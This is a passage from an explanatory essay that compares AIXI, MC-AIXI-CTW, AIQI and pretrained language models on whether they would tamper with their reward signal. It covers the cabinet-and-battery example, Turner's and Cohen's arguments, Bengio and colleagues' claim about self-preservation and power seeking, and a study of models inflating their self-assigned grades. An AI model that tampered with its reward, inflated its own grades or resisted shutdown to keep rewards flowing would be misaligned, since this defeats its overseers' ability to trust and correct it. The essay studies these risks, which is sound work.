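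Two other demonstrations in *AIXIjs* show how an agent might fail to tamper. One gives the agent a dogmatic prior, under which the squares next to it are probably traps where it would lose 5 units of reward per step forever. The agent loses only 1 per step by waiting in the corner, so it waits there for the whole simulation, although the maze has no traps. A prior belief that traps surrounded the blue tile would presumably have kept the agent from tampering.

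The other uses Thompson sampling, which in theory should eventually lead an agent to tamper if tampering yields enough reward and remains possible. In practice, the agent wasted many steps standing on empty squares where its latest randomly drawn hypothesis had placed the dispenser. None of 50 runs found the dispenser in the first 50 steps. A long-run guarantee is little help in predicting what an agent will do in a simulation of a few hundred steps.

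### Predicting the return without a model of the world

MC-AIXI-CTW spends most of its time imagining futures. AIQI, the model-free agent that Kim and Lee published in February 2026, does not imagine any. It predicts the total discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, which it rounds down to one of $M$ levels. The estimated value of an action is the average of these levels, weighted by their predicted probabilities:

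$$\hat Q(\text{history},a)=\sum_z z\cdot\psi(z\mid\text{history},a).$$

If the predictor $\psi$ gives a probability of 0.2 to a return of 0.9 and 0.8 to a return of 0.5, the action is worth 0.58.

The agent learns the true return only $H$ steps after an action, when the last reward arrives. Kim and Lee therefore use $N$ separate predictors that take turns, each handling every $N$th step. By a predictor's next turn, the true return for its previous prediction is available.

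Their theorem shows how to choose these numbers so that the agent is within a given margin of the best achievable value. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, it is enough for the agent to look 66 steps ahead, use 1,000 levels and 104 predictors, and act at random once in 1,000 steps.

However, the agent may take a very long time to get there. With a discount factor of 0.999999, the same formulas require random actions at most once in 100 million steps, and the agent must wait about 18 million steps to learn the result of a single choice. These settings are sufficient for the proof and may not all be necessary, but they suggest that such an agent would be slow to learn the long-term benefits of guarding its reward signal.

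AIQI can also miss a plan that AIXI would find. Kim and Lee proved this for an agent that learns from the records of another policy. Suppose tampering takes two steps, opening a cabinet and then attaching a battery to the reward wire. A predecessor attached the battery only one in ten times that it opened the cabinet. It got a reward of 1 when it attached the battery and 0 when it didn't, while doing the task gives a reward of 0.3. From these records, AIQI values opening the cabinet at 0.1 and keeps doing the task. AIXI values opening it at 1, because it would go on to attach the battery itself.

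If AIQI learns from its own experience, random actions eventually correct the mistake. With four actions and one random step in 1,000, AIQI takes two particular actions in a row by chance about once every 16 million steps. Once it has seen that attaching the battery brings reward, it will do so whenever the cabinet is open, which raises the value of opening the cabinet.

Kim and Lee also built a version that runs on a computer. It predicts returns using the same kind of trees as MC-AIXI-CTW. They compared the two agents on rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent, simplified poker and a 4-by-4 grid. Kim and Lee's agent, which is model-free, did better in the same computing time because it didn't have to search. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal play, but needs orders of magnitude more computation. Neither agent could represent a reward wire, since both use trees over recent bits.

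### Large pretrained predictors

A large language model has a far richer picture of the world than these trees. Developers first train it to predict text, which is closely related to compressing it. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of $1/8$, a suitable code can store that word in 3 bits, so better predictions mean a shorter file. Solomonoff's universal prior is the ideal case. A sequence $x$ that some program $q$ prints gets a weight of at least $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so the cost of storing it is

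$$-\log_2 \xi(x)\le \ell(q),$$

which means that the ideal predictor compresses every computable sequence at least as well as the shortest program that prints it.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in June 2026 that training a huge predictor on internet text can be seen as approximating this ideal with limited resources. They point to Self-AIXI and AIQI as evidence that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI does. The theory would then suggest adding explicit planning to the predictor to get a general agent.

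They also say that a "significant gap" remains between AIXI and current practice. Today's models have trouble with continual learning, very long contexts and robust planning. It is an open question how far the software around a model, or further training with rewards, amounts to planning like AIXI's. They compare universal AI theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine, and note that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of recent progress.

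AIXI is a method for learning, whereas a trained model is the result of learning. Genewein and colleagues therefore say the model should be compared with an AIXI that has already seen the same training data. Such an AIXI would have learned a great deal about cameras, computers and the people who run them. The proximal hypothesis would then need few extra bits, for the reason Cohen gave about agents that already model their equipment. A pretrained model has been trained on much of the same material, including discussions of reward tampering, so it can describe its own reward wire in a way that a suffix tree can't.

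No real system can consider every computable world. In *The World Is Bigger!*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied agents that are themselves computations inside a larger world, like a pattern in a cellular automaton. They proved that capacity limits such an agent however large it is. AIXI has no such limit, but it isn't computable. A pretrained model's picture of the world therefore has to be rough. A rough picture may still be enough for the paper test, because knowing that a camera determines the reward takes much less detail than simulating the building.

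### The six properties compared

The table shows what happens to each property the original argument uses. The last column covers a pretrained predictor with planning added through either explicit search or further training with rewards.

| Property | AIXI | MC-AIXI-CTW | AIQI | Pretrained predictor with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility is the sum of received rewards | Kept, by definition | Kept, since it adds up rewards in sampled futures | Kept, since it predicts the sum directly | Unknown, since the planning may pursue something else |
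| Hypotheses include worlds where the agent can alter the signal | Kept, since they cover all computable worlds | Weakened to patterns in recent bits | Lost, since it has no hypotheses about worlds | Kept, since its training text describes sensors and computers |
| Plans rationally and gives up reward for information | Kept, by definition | Weakened by sampling and a short search | Lost, since it doesn't plan and explores at random | Weakened, by an unknown amount |
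| Long horizon | Kept, if the designer chooses one | Weakened to 2–12 steps in tests | Weakened, since long horizons slow its learning | Unknown, since it depends on the planning and training |
| Reward keeps arriving while the agent acts | Kept in Hutter's basic model | Kept, since its percepts never end | Kept, by assumption | Lost, if developers stop giving rewards after training |
| Actions can secure the signal | Unknown, since it depends on the environment | Lost in the test games | Lost in the test games | Unknown, since it depends on the system's access and abilities |

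AIQI lacks two of the properties but can still learn to tamper in the long run. However, an agent needs something like them to tamper successfully on the first attempt, or to behave well until nobody can stop it. The most worrying version of the argument relies on these abilities, which the small computable agents lack and pretrained models have to some degree.

Whether the argument applies to a pretrained model depends largely on whether the model still receives rewards after training. In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen notes that ChatGPT's users have no way to enter rewards while using it, and that its developers supply them during training. Such a model has no reward signal to seize during use, unlike a system that keeps learning from its users' ratings or a planner that receives a score while it works.

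### Does training make reward the goal?

The first entry in the last column is the most important. AIXI is defined by a formula that maximizes reward, but a neural network trained with rewards is not. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that AIXI is therefore a misleading guide to such networks. He claimed that reward shapes a trained policy but does not automatically become the policy's goal.

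A simple training method called REINFORCE shows where reward comes in. After the network takes action $a$ and receives reward $r$, the method changes the network's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(a\mid\text{history}),$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size and $b$ is a baseline, such as the recent average reward. The formula makes an action more likely if it brought more reward than usual and less likely if it brought less. Reward determines how large the change is, and the network need not receive it as an input. When the network later chooses an action, nothing in this method makes it predict rewards and add them up.

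Training can therefore reinforce only what the network does. Suppose a cleaning robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of covering its camera at each step. Over a million steps of training, the chance that it does so even once is about 0.1%. Otherwise, training strengthens whatever makes the robot clean. If the robot later understands that covering the camera would bring high reward, it may be no more inclined to do so than Omohundro's chess machine is to increase its win counter.

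This is a serious objection to applying conclusions about AIXI directly to trained networks. It has less force against a system that explicitly compares predicted rewards. AIQI also learns from experience, but it chooses actions by maximizing predicted return. If someone adds a planner of that kind to a pretrained model, the planner will select actions for their predicted reward, however the model was trained.

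Cohen's reply applies even without an explicit planner. He argues that an agent can succeed at new tasks only if it reasons about where its reward comes from. His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. A simpler case shows why training would favour this ability. Suppose each new game has ten levers, only one of which gives a reward of 1 per pull, and that lever changes from game to game. A network that always pulls the same lever gets an average total reward of 5 over 50 rounds. One that tries the levers in turn and stays with the first that gives a reward averages 45.5. Training will strongly favour the second policy, which has to observe its reward and use it to decide what to do next.

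Suppose an eleventh lever makes the reward counter read 1 without playing the game. If the second policy tries that lever first, it will stay with it. Cohen thinks a more capable agent would also consider why levers produce reward, and so would think about the counter before touching it. He thinks this applies to most economically useful work, because nobody can give an agent a complete model of the real world in advance, as they can for chess.

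The reply makes it plausible that capable agents will have beliefs about their reward, but it doesn't quite show that they will pursue the reward signal itself. A network could learn "find the lever that wins this game" or "find whatever makes the counter go up", and both rules earn the same reward as long as there is no eleventh lever. These rules correspond to the distal and proximal hypotheses, now inside a network. For AIXI, one can at least compare the lengths of the two programs, but nobody knows how strongly ordinary training favours one rule over the other. The reply also has little bearing on a network that receives no rewards after training and so never has to infer what is being rewarded.

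Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and others restated the argument in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They write that an AI that gained control of its reward mechanism would have an incentive to preserve itself and acquire power and resources so that the maximum rewards continued. They add that self-preservation together with reward tampering is, "if feasible", the optimal strategy for maximizing reward. This is easy to accept as a claim about optimal strategies, since no strategy can earn more than the maximum reward at every step. Turner's objection is that training may not produce an agent that looks for the optimal strategy. Bengio and his coauthors also list a separate danger, goal misgeneralization, in which an AI behaves as intended during training but has learned some other goal. That danger is compatible with Turner's view, and an agent with such a goal might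 still seek power for the reasons Omohundro gave.

Experiments with language models don't yet settle the question. In a November 2025 study, Africa and Ting used REINFORCE for 500 rounds to train models that graded their own work. When the grade served as the reward, it exceeded accuracy by only about 0.20 on film reviews, far less than on summaries, perhaps because a right answer is easier to recognize for film reviews. When the grades didn't affect the reward, the models hardly overrated themselves on film reviews or arithmetic. Giving high grades was easy, and the models did it often enough for training to reinforce it, so Turner's account explains the result as well as Cohen's does. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* mentions that a leading AI developer has seen one of its models try and fail to tamper with its reward. Africa and Ting warn that taking self-assigned grades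 out of the reward may not stop more capable models from inflating their grades to influence whether people deploy them.
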